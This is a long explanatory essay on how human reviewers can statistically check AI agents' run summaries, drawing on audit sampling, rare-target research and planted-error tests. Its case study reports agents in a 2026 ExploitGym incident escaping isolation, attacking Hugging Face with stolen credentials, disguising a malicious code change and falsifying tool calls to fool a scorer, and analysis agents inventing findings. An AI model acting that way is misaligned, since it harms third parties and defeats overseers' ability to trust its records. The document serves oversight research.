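A reviewer who reads everything has b = n, so the detection rate is d. With f errors, and an independent chance of recognising each, the probability of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − d × b/n)^f

The table applies this to the week in which two of the 200 runs were bad. The last column gives the probability that a run is sound after the reviewer has read all of it and found no errors. Before the review, that probability is 99%.

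| Recognition rate | Catches at least one by reading 20 runs | Catches at least one by reading all 200 | Runs to read for a 95% chance | Run is sound after a clean full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 100% | 155 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 99% | 173 | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 96% | 195 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 75% | Impossible | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 51% | Impossible | 99.3% |

If the recognition rate is below about 0.78, even reading everything gives less than a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two errors. The table overstates the chance for a reviewer who reads everything, because it treats the two errors as independent. If both involve a statistical trick that the reviewer doesn't understand, the reviewer will probably miss both.

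A low recognition rate also makes reviewers underestimate the error rate from a random sample. A reviewer who finds ten bad runs among 1,000 would estimate a rate of 1%, but if they recognise only half of the bad runs they read, the true rate is about 2%. Finding no errors in 20 runs rules out error rates above about 14% if the reviewer recognises every bad run, but only those above 28% if they recognise half. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this bias.

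Reading more slowly can catch more errors even though it covers fewer runs. Suppose one reviewer skims 20 of 200 runs and recognises 40% of the errors in them, while another reads ten carefully and recognises 90%. The skimmer has a 4% chance of catching any given bad run, and the careful reader has a 4.5% chance.

The PCAOB says that adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct of a firm's practice can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. This is plausible for an invoice, where a supervisor can check the same number on the same page. Reducing the risk that far is much harder with the records of AI agents, as three experienced investigators found in the summer of 2026.

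### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

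Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a single transcript of 2 million tokens, so the investigators had agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

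Those agents wrote more than 55 pages of analysis per investigator per day, which the three investigators could have read but had little hope of checking. The pages were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings, and the messages and reasoning behind them made little sense out of context. The investigators also ran twelve searches across all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but they didn't have time to read or use much of the analysis from three of those searches.

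The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but the analysis agents had usually picked those parts. They concluded that they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. Wijk and colleagues explain in their footnotes that one agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and that another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A reviewer can't refute such a claim by opening one transcript, because any single transcript is compatible with almost any difference between the sets.

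Another mistake was one of emphasis. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A different analysis agent, which the investigators had follow up, suggested that the original account might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A reviewer could check either account against the transcript, confirm that the events were reported correctly, and still misjudge how serious they were.

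The investigators made a similar mistake. They saw the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and reasoning and took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, with far more transcripts available, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. They had opened the right material weeks earlier but lacked the context to understand it.

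They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also worried about deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

The investigators understandably relied on the agents, since they could not have done a comparable investigation in six days without them. Checking a small random sample of the agents' claims might still have been worth the time. If tracing a claim to its transcript took half an hour, 60 claims would take 30 hours. Finding no errors would put the error rate below about 5%, or below about 10% if the investigators recognised only half the errors. However, tracing can't reliably catch a description that softens what happened unless the reviewer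 asks whether the description is fair as well as whether the events occurred.

### Testing whether the source is complete and genuine

The investigators tested how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and having an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. The test starts from a record separate from the transcripts being checked, as an auditor's test for unrecorded debts starts from a record outside the accounts.

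An early version of this test changed the investigation. The investigators then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

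That early test also provides rare evidence of a recognition rate. OpenAI later searched the same 285 transcripts more thoroughly and traced six of the 15 messages to their writers. The original search had therefore found at most half of what was there, although the transcripts were open and the search was for specific messages.

On the larger set, the results were much better:

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
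|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of that activity, because some were cut short or had gaps. Their sample supports the higher figure fairly well. One of the 100 messages was untraced, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share written by missing agents at about 4.7%.

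The test couldn't reveal agents that never wrote on the board, and it didn't measure whether the thousand pages of analysis described the transcripts correctly. But it suits reviewers because each message either has a matching action or doesn't, so they can confirm a match quickly without understanding the whole incident.

A complete transcript can still be false. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators looked for subtle falsifications but found only small, obvious experiments. More sophisticated tampering might not be visible in a transcript at all. An earlier search for deception had missed even the obvious cases. The investigators came across some of them in follow-up work and then added a dedicated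 search.

If a summary accurately repeats a falsified step in the source, a reviewer who compares the two will always miss the error, because the summary matches the source. To catch it, the reviewer needs a record that the agent couldn't change, such as logs kept by the server it connected to. Few reviewers could check every step this way, but they could check the handful that the verdict depends on.

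### When one fault fills the transcript

The UK AI Security Institute found a larger collection easier to review. It examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, to learn whether the models' scores reflected their abilities or problems with the test.

The researchers first read a selection of failed attempts from ten tasks. Some models refused the task, and others gave up after a while. The researchers then used simple counts to look for these patterns. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model had mostly typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its low score was therefore a poor measure of what it could do.

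The next steps were keyword searches and scans in which another model, GPT-4.1, checked individual messages for particular statements. The scans were more reliable on individual messages than on whole transcripts. Scanning ten failed attempts from each model cost about £30 per statement.

Manual reading worked here because the fault was repetitive. Anyone who opened one of those long transcripts would have seen the refusals within a page, and once the researchers knew the wording, they could find it everywhere with a keyword search. That search would still miss any refusal phrased in unexpected words. A single changed scoring rule is harder to spot by reading and has no repeated wording to search for.

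The researchers spot-checked the scanner's positive and negative results, but thought statistical validation would have been better. They also suggested that a tighter manual review protocol could include sampling to set limits on how common a feature is across all the transcripts. If readers found no sign of the feature in 300 random transcripts, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 1%, provided they would have noticed the feature if it were there.

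### How rarity affects recognition

People are often worse at noticing things that seldom appear. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes this problem with reference to searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers changed only how often the target appeared. Radiologists and airport security officers show patterns similar to those of novices, though early laboratory studies with radiologists had mixed results.

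*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two changes that could explain why people miss rare targets. People demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and they give up searching sooner when they haven't seen one.

People may miss very rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in their study who were looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the rarest items were also harder to see, rarity would account for only part of the gap.

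In the 200-run example, two runs (1%) contain a decisive error of any kind, and a particular kind, such as a changed scoring rule, could be far rarer. A reviewer who reads 20 whole runs and recognises 92% of decisive errors has an 18% chance of catching at least one of the two bad runs. If the recognition rate is 27%, the chance is 5%.

Reviewers shouldn't use these figures unadjusted, because the experiments used pictures that people judged in seconds, while a reviewer may spend hours on one run. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that changing the conditions readily reduced misses of rare targets, and linked many of the misses to people responding too quickly. A reviewer who can reopen a run before signing it off has less reason to make that kind of mistake.

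Feedback may matter even more. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people looking for road hazards or abnormal blood cells became reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks did the opposite and began to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category.

What reviewers of AI summaries learn about their past approvals may affect how readily they object. If a team hears each week that 198 of its 200 approvals caused no trouble, its reviewer could become less inclined to object. A reviewer who never learns what happened to the approved runs might instead start flagging trivial discrepancies. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility with agent transcripts, so a team that needs to know how often its reviewer recognises errors has to measure it.

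Telling reviewers to concentrate probably won't help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed to remove it, including forced delays before answering and live displays of the areas a person hadn't yet looked at. A progress bar showing unread steps might therefore help less than its designers expect.

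A second reading by the same reviewer catches fewer new errors than it would if the two readings were independent. Two independent readings would catch 84% of errors if each caught 60%. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that people who searched the same displays twice missed the same target both times almost twice as often as expected by chance (12.8% against 6.8%), because some targets are hard to see. Experiments on rare targets have found mixed results from having a different person do the second search.

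### Planting known errors

A team can measure how well a reviewer recognises errors by planting some in material the reviewer is about to read. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

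In the 200-run example, a colleague could pick one of the 20 runs the reviewer will read each week and alter a copy of its summary. The colleague can plant a distortion by changing a claim so that the log contradicts it, or an omission by removing every mention of a fact that matters. Omissions are harder to plant, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. After the reviewer gives a verdict, the colleague reveals the planted error and the reviewer judges the original summary. This adds little reading, because the reviewer has already read the run.

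A colleague should plant errors only in runs that the reviewer will open. If the errors were spread over all 200 runs, the reviewer would never reach most of them, and the result would depend on which runs were selected as well as on whether the reviewer recognised the errors.

If the reviewer finds k of m planted errors, the estimated recognition rate is k/m. After 50 weeks, a reviewer who has found 35 of 50 has an estimated rate of 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. The team can use this rate to correct its other figures. For example, if the reviewer also found ten real errors in the 1,000 runs, the best estimate of the true number is 10/0.7, or about 14. Uncertainty about the recognition rate alone gives a range from 12 to 18.

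Planting errors can also improve recognition. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. The extra trials came either in one block, where half had a target, or scattered through the session, where all of them did, with no clear difference between the two arrangements. The students also took slightly longer to decide that a display had no target, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Another of the team's experiments suggests that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

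The same approach works for AI analysts. An investigator could insert known events into copies of transcripts, give the copies to the analysis agents, and count how many of the events appear in their reports. Wijk and colleagues did something close to this with dates and times. Their transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those times from actions whose times they knew. To test the method, they hid the known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

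### Objections to planting

That test also shows how known answers can make a method look more accurate than it is. The known times tended to be close together, which made the times between them easy to estimate. Where they were sparse, the estimates were less reliable, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Planted errors may be unrepresentative in the same way, because an error that a colleague invents in ten minutes will probably be easier to spot than one that arose during a long and confusing run.

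The obvious remedy is to copy real errors. A team that finds about ten a year in its random samples can recreate them in other runs and record the recognition rate for each kind. Using realistic errors matters for improving recognition as well as measuring it. When Becker and colleagues had people look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted targets matched it. A reviewer who regularly sees planted wrong numbers might get better at spotting them but not at spotting a missing approval.

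Planting errors may also make the reviewer more alert, which would raise the detection rate being measured. With one planted error a week, about 6% of the runs the reviewer reads contain an error, instead of 1%. A team that plants errors for three months and then stops can't assume that the measured rate still applies. If the team keeps planting them, the measured rate does apply, and the extra alertness is a benefit. Becker and colleagues used far more targets, which appeared in 25% of all trials in the version with scattered trials, so their results don't show whether one planted error in 20 runs would be enough to help.

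Reviewers who expect tests may start to report errors that aren't there. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, where the target was a T. That rate may not carry over to summaries, because whether an omission is an error is often a matter of opinion. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people report too many. A team should therefore count false alarms as well as misses, and give accurate feedback about both.

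A planted error could also end up in a final decision, for example if someone forwards the altered summary before the colleague reveals the test. The team can guard against this by keeping the original locked, having someone other than the reviewer hold the list of planted errors, and blocking approval of a run until its test is over. It should also tell reviewers that tests happen, though not when, because they would probably find out within a year and could reasonably resent the secrecy.

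Even a carefully designed test can't include errors that nobody has thought of. Before Wijk and colleagues discovered falsified tool calls, they had no reason to test whether their analysis agents would notice one. A high score on planted errors would have made them more confident in a search that was missing falsified tool calls entirely. A measured recognition rate therefore applies only to the kinds of error in the test. When a new kind turns up, the team has to add it to the test and consider rereading old runs that it had passed.

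## How to divide a fixed reading budget among the three checks

The reviewer of the 200 runs can read 8,000 steps a week, but checking every citation would take 15,000. Each step read for a citation also leaves fewer for reading whole runs, so the reviewer has to decide how much of each check to do.

### A mixed plan

In one reasonable plan, the reviewer first picks the five claims in each summary that the verdict most depends on and opens the three steps cited for each claim. The reviewer then reads in full the eight runs that a risk signal ranks highest, plus four drawn at random from the other 192.

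| Part of the plan | Steps | Share of decisive errors it exposes | Share per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited steps for five claims in all 200 runs | 3,000 | 30% (assumed) | 10% |
| Eight highest-risk runs | 3,200 | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| Four random runs from the other 192 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 0.8% |
| Total | 7,800 | | |

The reviewer has 200 steps left, plus about 180 saved because the 12 runs read in full already include their own cited steps. These spare steps are useful when a check finds something.

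The first assumption is fairly cautious. Distortions made up 23% of the major errors in the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, and 67% of the most harmful errors in the notes that Taylor and colleagues studied. Cited steps can expose 30% of decisive errors only if distortions make up at least 30% of those errors and nearly always fall in the five chosen claims.

The second assumption is more optimistic. Eight runs are 4% of the week's total, so a signal that puts 40% of the bad runs among those eight finds ten times as many as random selection would. The verifier that Masimov and colleagues tested did about that well on claims about heart disease, but nobody has shown that a signal can do so on agent runs.

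Let a be the share of decisive errors that the cited steps expose, d the recognition rate, and R the chance that a bad run is among the 12 that the reviewer reads in full. Since 60% of bad runs fall outside the top eight, and each of those has a 4/192 chance of selection,

R = 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/192 = 0.4125

If the checks work independently, the chance of missing a given bad run is

miss = (1 − a × d) × (1 − R × d)

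With perfect recognition, the chance of missing a given bad run is 0.7 × 0.5875, or about 0.41. The chance of missing both bad runs is the square of that, 0.17, so the plan finds at least one about 83% of the time. With a recognition rate of 0.7, this falls to about 68%. Checking twenty random runs takes slightly more reading and finds at least one 19% of the time with perfect recognition and 14% at 0.7.

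The mixed plan catches both bad runs only 35% of the time. Over 50 weeks, the reviewer would still approve about 41 bad runs, compared with 90 under random sampling.

The appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard multiplies risks in the same way. It treats the risk of missing a material misstatement as the product of four risks: that the misstatement arises, that the company's controls fail to stop it, that the auditor's other procedures miss it, and that the detailed sample misses it. An auditor can set the overall risk and calculate from it how thorough the sample must be. For example, if the allowed overall risk is 5%, the misstatement is assumed certain to arise, controls fail half the time and other procedures miss 30%, the sample can have up to a 33% chance of missing it.

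A reviewer can do the same calculation. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two bad runs, the plan can have at most a 22% chance of missing each one. If the other two parts of the plan stay the same and the reviewer recognises every bad run they check, the eight highest-risk runs would have to include 67% of the bad ones. The PCAOB cautions that its model doesn't include every factor, and the PCAOB also assumes that auditors recognise nearly every misstatement they see.

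### When another plan does better

The next table compares the mixed plan with three simpler ones, assuming perfect recognition. In the plan that checks only citations, the reviewer checks the same five claims in each run and spends the rest of the budget on less important claims, which reveal no further decisive errors. For the plan that reads the 20 riskiest runs, we assume that a working signal places 55% of the bad runs among those 20.

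| Chance of finding at least one of two bad runs | Mixed plan | Citations only | 20 riskiest runs | 20 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 83% | 51% | 80% | 19% |
| The signal is no better than chance | 57% | 51% | 19% | 19% |
| All decisive errors are omissions | 65% | 0% | 80% | 19% |
| Useless signal, and all errors are omissions | 12% | 0% | 19% | 19% |
| The signal ranks every bad run low | 53% | 51% | 0% | 19% |
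| The signal ranks every bad run low, and all errors are omissions | 4% | 0% | 0% | 19% |

The mixed plan isn't the best in every row. If all the errors are omissions and the signal works, checking citations uses 3,000 steps and finds nothing, so the reviewer should read more high-risk runs instead. Even when both assumptions hold, reading the 20 riskiest runs would beat the mixed plan if they contained more than 59% of the bad runs. But that plan depends entirely on the signal, and a team that has never measured its signal can't tell which row applies.

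Random reading beats the mixed plan only when both of the other checks fail. If the signal is useless, the mixed plan is still better when checking the cited steps exposes more than about 4% of decisive errors. If all the errors are omissions, the mixed plan is better when the eight riskiest runs include more than about 8% of the bad runs, which is twice what chance would give. A team would do worse with the mixed plan only if it were quite unlucky or faced someone who knows how it checks.

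The independence assumption matters about as much as the quality of the signal. If the signal also flags every run in which the cited steps expose an error, the 83% falls to 65%. If the two checks never overlap, it rises to 91%. If the two bad runs share a cause, so that the plan catches both or neither, the chance of catching them is only 59%.

A lower recognition rate reduces every plan's chances, but it changes the ranking only if the reviewer is better at some kinds of reading than others. That seems likely, because it is easier to know what to look for when comparing a claim with three steps than when reading 400. If recognition is 0.9 for cited steps and 0.4 for whole runs, the mixed plan finds at least one bad run about 63% of the time, compared with 8% for reading 20 random runs.

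A team that finds mostly omissions can keep the plan and shift some of its reading from claims to uncited steps. Checking three claims per run instead of five frees 1,200 steps, more than the 800 needed to open the four uncited steps per run that changed something outside the agent's workspace.

### What the four random runs are for

Reading the random runs raises the chance of finding at least one bad run only from 82% to 83%. Reading the next four runs on the risk list instead would raise it to 85%, if those four contained another 5% of the bad runs.

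They are meant to show what the signal misses. According to a formula from Choi and colleagues, 12 sound runs that weren't selected at random establish only that at least 6% of the week's runs are sound.

One week of random draws adds almost nothing to that. If all four randomly drawn runs are sound, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among unflagged runs is 53%. After 26 weeks, the reviewer has read 104 randomly drawn runs. If all of them were sound, the limit is 2.8%, provided that the process hasn't changed and the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of errors, the limit is 4.1%.

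A 2.8% rate of bad runs would still mean about five a week among the 192, compared with an average of 1.2 in the example. If the true average is 1.2, 104 random runs would all be sound about half the time. The random part can therefore rule out a very high rate of bad runs within half a year, but it can't show that the signal works as well as the team hopes.

It can help the team interpret a period with no bad runs found, though. If the signal works, the eight flagged runs should include a bad one in about 64% of weeks, so five weeks without finding one would be very unusual. This could mean the signal has stopped working or the agent has stopped making decisive errors. The team can't tell which from the flagged runs alone, but a bad run among the random ones would suggest that the signal has stopped working.

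The reviewer can also use the runs read in full to test the citation check. If the signal flags 40% of the bad runs, the reviewer will read about 21 flagged bad runs in 26 weeks. By checking the five claims before reading each run, the reviewer can record whether the cited steps alone would have exposed the error. If they would have in six of the 21 runs, the citation check's estimated detection rate is 29%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 52%. This estimate applies to flagged runs, which may not be typical.

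A team that mainly wants to estimate its error rate should divide the reading differently from one that wants to find errors. The usual rule for estimating a rate is to sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of results within it. Here, about 10% of the flagged runs and 0.6% of the others are bad, so a reviewer would take about two of the 12 full readings from the flagged runs and ten from the rest. To find errors, the same reviewer should read all eight flagged runs.

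*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) combines targeting and random selection in each draw. Its method, ATLAS, was designed to check wildlife records that determine payments to landowners. It favours groups of records where the right label is uncertain and a correction would affect the payment most, but mixes in a fixed share of random selection so that every record can be drawn. The resulting error limits remain valid even if the predictions are poor.

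On 33,403 records from Kenya, ATLAS needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. A reviewer could use ATLAS to draw the 12 full readings instead of fixing a split of eight and four. But reading 603 runs at 12 a week would take 50 weeks, and a margin of two percentage points is far too wide when the error rate is about 1%.

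### What to do after finding an error

How a reviewer should respond to an error depends on which check found it. The next table uses the plan's assumptions with perfect recognition.

| Where the reviewer finds the error | How often | Response |
|---|---|---|
| In one of the eight flagged runs | About two weeks in three | Reject the run, find the cause and recheck similar summaries |
| In the cited steps of a run not due for full reading | About one week in three | Read that run in full, then recheck similar summaries |
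| In one of the four random runs | About once in 40 weeks | Do all of the above and draw more unflagged runs |

If the reviewer finds an error in a run's cited steps, reading the run in full means reading another 385 steps, slightly more than the reserve of 380. This happens about once every three weeks, so it adds only modestly to the average reading load, but the reviewer will sometimes need extra time.

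To recheck similar summaries, the reviewer has to know what caused the error. The June edition of GAO's audit manual (2026) requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of each deviation and consider its effect on other parts of the audit. For example, if a summary leaves out a change to a scoring rule, the reviewer can search the other research runs for edits to scoring files. Opening two such steps in each of 49 runs means reading only 98 steps. If the cause is a new summarising model, every summary it wrote is suspect.

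The PCAOB expects auditors to inquire more broadly when they discover fraud than when they discover an error. If a contractor deliberately hid skipped work in one run, its clean results elsewhere are weaker evidence than they seemed.

An error in a random run is more concerning than one in a flagged run because the signal missed it. It could still be an occasional miss that the team should expect, and reading eight more unflagged runs helps to tell the difference. If 0.6% of unflagged runs are bad, there is only a 5% chance of finding another bad one among the eight. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance is 57%. A second find would be a good reason to hold all the week's unflagged approvals until the team knows more. The extra runs add 3,200 steps to read, so the team needs either more time or permission to delay.

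The reviewer should also finish the original random sample after finding an error, because stopping there would make the results harder to combine with those of other weeks. GAO requires the same of auditors who test compliance with the law.

GAO tells auditors not to enlarge a disappointing sample and then judge the result by the original tables, though teams are often tempted to keep adding items until the sample looks acceptable. Suppose an auditor accepts a control if 45 items contain no deviations. If the true deviation rate is 5%, the control passes by luck about 10% of the time. Now suppose an auditor who finds one deviation checks 32 more items and accepts the control if those are clean. A sample of 77 with one deviation allowed, planned from the start, would also carry a risk of about 10%. But this procedure gives the control two chances to pass, which raises the total risk to 14.5%.

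### Sequential sampling

A reviewer who uses *sequential sampling* can safely decide after each result whether to continue, provided the stopping rule allows for this in advance. *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees* (Kato and Nakagawa, 2026) sets out a version for auditors. After checking each randomly chosen item, the auditor compares the error rate so far with two limits. The auditor stops and concludes that the population has too many errors if the rate is above the upper limit, or stops and accepts the population if the rate is below the lower one. Otherwise, the auditor checks another item. If the rate never crosses a limit, the auditor ends up checking everything and knows for certain whether the population has too many errors.

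The limits change as the sample grows. Kato and Nakagawa set them by simulating thousands of audits, so that the total chance of a wrong decision, across every point where the auditor could stop, stays at about 5%. They tested the method on three public sets of company records, each in 1,000 random orders.

| Items in the set | Actual error rate | Tolerable rate | Average number checked | Wrong decisions |
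|---|---|---|---|---|
| 776 | 39.3% | 30% | 34 (4.4%) | 2.2% |
| 5,627 | 0.07% | 1% | 429 (7.6%) | 0% |
| 6,752 | 1.27% | 1% | 913 (13.5%) | 4.6% |

Checking stops early when the actual error rate is far from the tolerable rate and takes much longer when the two are close. In the second row, which is the most relevant to the reviewer, accepting the set took an average of 429 checks even with almost no errors. That is more than two years of random draws at four runs a week.

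ATLAS also produces limits that hold whenever the auditor stops, and *Planning* points out that an auditor using Bayesian methods can update the estimate after each item without fixing a sample size. All these methods suit a team tracking an error rate over months better than one trying to find a single bad run this week.

Sequential sampling can go on for a long time, so the team also needs a maximum sample size and a rule for what to do on reaching it. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends stopping when the sample is as large as an ordinary fixed sample would be, then accepting or rejecting the batch by the fixed sample's rule. Election auditors can be stricter. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) suggests setting a maximum number of draws and counting every ballot by hand if the sample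 reaches it without confirming the result. In *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020), officials choose after each round whether to accept the result, count everything or draw again.

The election rule is safer because uncertainty leads to more checking instead of approval. A reviewer who can't read all 200 runs could apply the rule to a small group, such as the 12 runs that used a new tool, and hold those runs until someone has read all 12.

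### When reading everything is cheaper

Under the PCAOB's standard, accepting some uncertainty is justified only by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion. For one run, the calculation is simple. Suppose reading it costs c, approving it when it is bad loses L, and it has a probability p of being bad. Reading prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so it is worthwhile when

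p > c / (d × L)

In the contractor example, c is $100 and L is $5,000, so the break-even probability is 2% with perfect recognition and 2.9% with a recognition rate of 0.7. The average run has a 1% chance of being bad. Reading all 200 runs would cost $20,000 a week and prevent $10,000 of losses, so the team shouldn't read them all.

The manufacturing expert W. Edwards Deming used a similar cost ratio for parts arriving at a factory. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming denounced accepting shipments based on samples as a waste of money and proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. If every item has the same known chance of a defect and costs the same to inspect, inspection is worthwhile either for all of them or for none, so sampling is never the cheapest choice.

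This objection to spot checks is serious, but it depends on conditions that agent runs don't meet. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the rule's assumptions, which include a final test that catches any product with a defective part. A team approving runs may have no later test, in which case L has to include all the damage a missed error could do. The runs also differ in risk, and because the team doesn't know the error rate, reading some runs can change what it believes about the others.

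The results of the calculation vary widely across the parts of the mixed plan. Each row's value excludes errors that the parts above it have already caught.

| Part of the plan | Weekly cost | Loss prevented with perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Cited steps for five claims | $750 | $3,000 |
| Eight highest-risk runs | $800 | $2,800 |
| Four random runs | $400 | About $90 |

The first two parts easily pay for themselves. The random runs cost about $310 a week more than they save by catching errors, so the team is paying that much to learn whether the other two parts still work. If the signal became useless, each week the plan would miss an average of about 0.5 more bad runs, at a cost of roughly $2,500. The random runs are worth the money if they help the team notice such a failure early, but with only four a week, the team will often be slow to notice.

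When the plan is complete, an average of 0.82 bad runs remain among the 188 that nobody has read in full. Reading the rest of each of those runs would cost about $18,100 in total, which is worthwhile only if each missed error costs more than about $22,000. With a recognition rate of 0.7, that threshold rises to about $28,000 because the extra reading catches fewer of the remaining errors.

The same threshold applies to a single run. If approving a run by mistake could cost $100,000, the team should read it in full, even if no signal flags it and its cited steps are all correct. If more than eight runs a week are that costly, the reviewer will have to read fewer random runs or delay approvals.

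Sometimes a team can't read any more and has to approve or reject a run as it stands. If one bad approval cancels out 199 good ones, Bańka and Chudziak's rule requires at least a 99.5% chance that the run is sound before the team approves it. An unflagged run whose five claims pass has about a 99.6% chance of being sound if the plan's assumptions hold, so the team can approve it. The chance falls to 99.3% if the signal is useless and to 99.4% if all decisive errors are omissions. In either of those cases, the team should reject the run or delay it until someone can read it.
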